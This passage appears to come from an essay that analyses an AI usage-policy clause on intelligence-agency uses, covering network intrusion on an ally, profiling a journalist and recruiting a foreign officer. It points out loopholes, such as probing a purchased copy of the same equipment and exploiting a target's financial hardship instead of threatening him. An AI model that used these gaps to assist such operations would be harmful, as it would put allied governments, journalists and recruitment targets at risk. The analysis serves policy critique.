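Whether the clause allows the request about the phone network depends on facts it doesn't cover. If the phone company asked for the test, the agency has permission and there is no problem. If the agency wants to listen to the ally's ministers, the work fits none of the listed purposes, unless the ministers are suspected of something serious. The agency might instead think Chinese hackers are already inside the network and fear that warning the ally would tip them off. Its purpose would then be counterintelligence,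 which the clause allows, but its method would be secretly breaking into a friendly country's phone company. The developer may have agreed to help defend that country's government, and it's unclear from the clause whether a private phone company's network counts as one of the government's.

The agency could also easily get around the rule by buying the same switching equipment that the phone company uses and looking for flaws in its own copy. It owns that copy, so it needs no special approval under the clause, and it could then use any flaws it finds against the ally without further help from the model. Anthropic's public policy has a similar gap, since it permits security research on systems the user owns.

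The clause forbids profiling the journalist if the agency is interested in her reporting and allows it if she works for a foreign intelligence service. Spies do sometimes pose as reporters, and the profile may be the agency's only way to find out whether she is a spy. The clause requires written grounds first, which rules out a profile based on a hunch. It is less clear about a reporter for a state broadcaster, who works for a foreign government in the ordinary sense. It also doesn't address an agency that only wants to identify the official who talks to the journalist. The agency would say the official is the target, but it would have to search her contacts to find him.

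The recruitment request passes if the target is, for example, an officer in a foreign missile programme and a senior official approves. The clause rules out blackmail, as Quinlan did, but people can be pressured without being threatened. Suppose the model learns from the officer's messages that his daughter needs an operation he can't afford, and drafts an offer to pay for it. He could refuse, but much less freely than he could refuse a consulting fee. Anthropic banned the suspected contractor for Chinese state security partly for looking for people with money troubles. The clause also doesn't cover what the agency owes the officer afterwards, although his own government may execute him if it finds the message.
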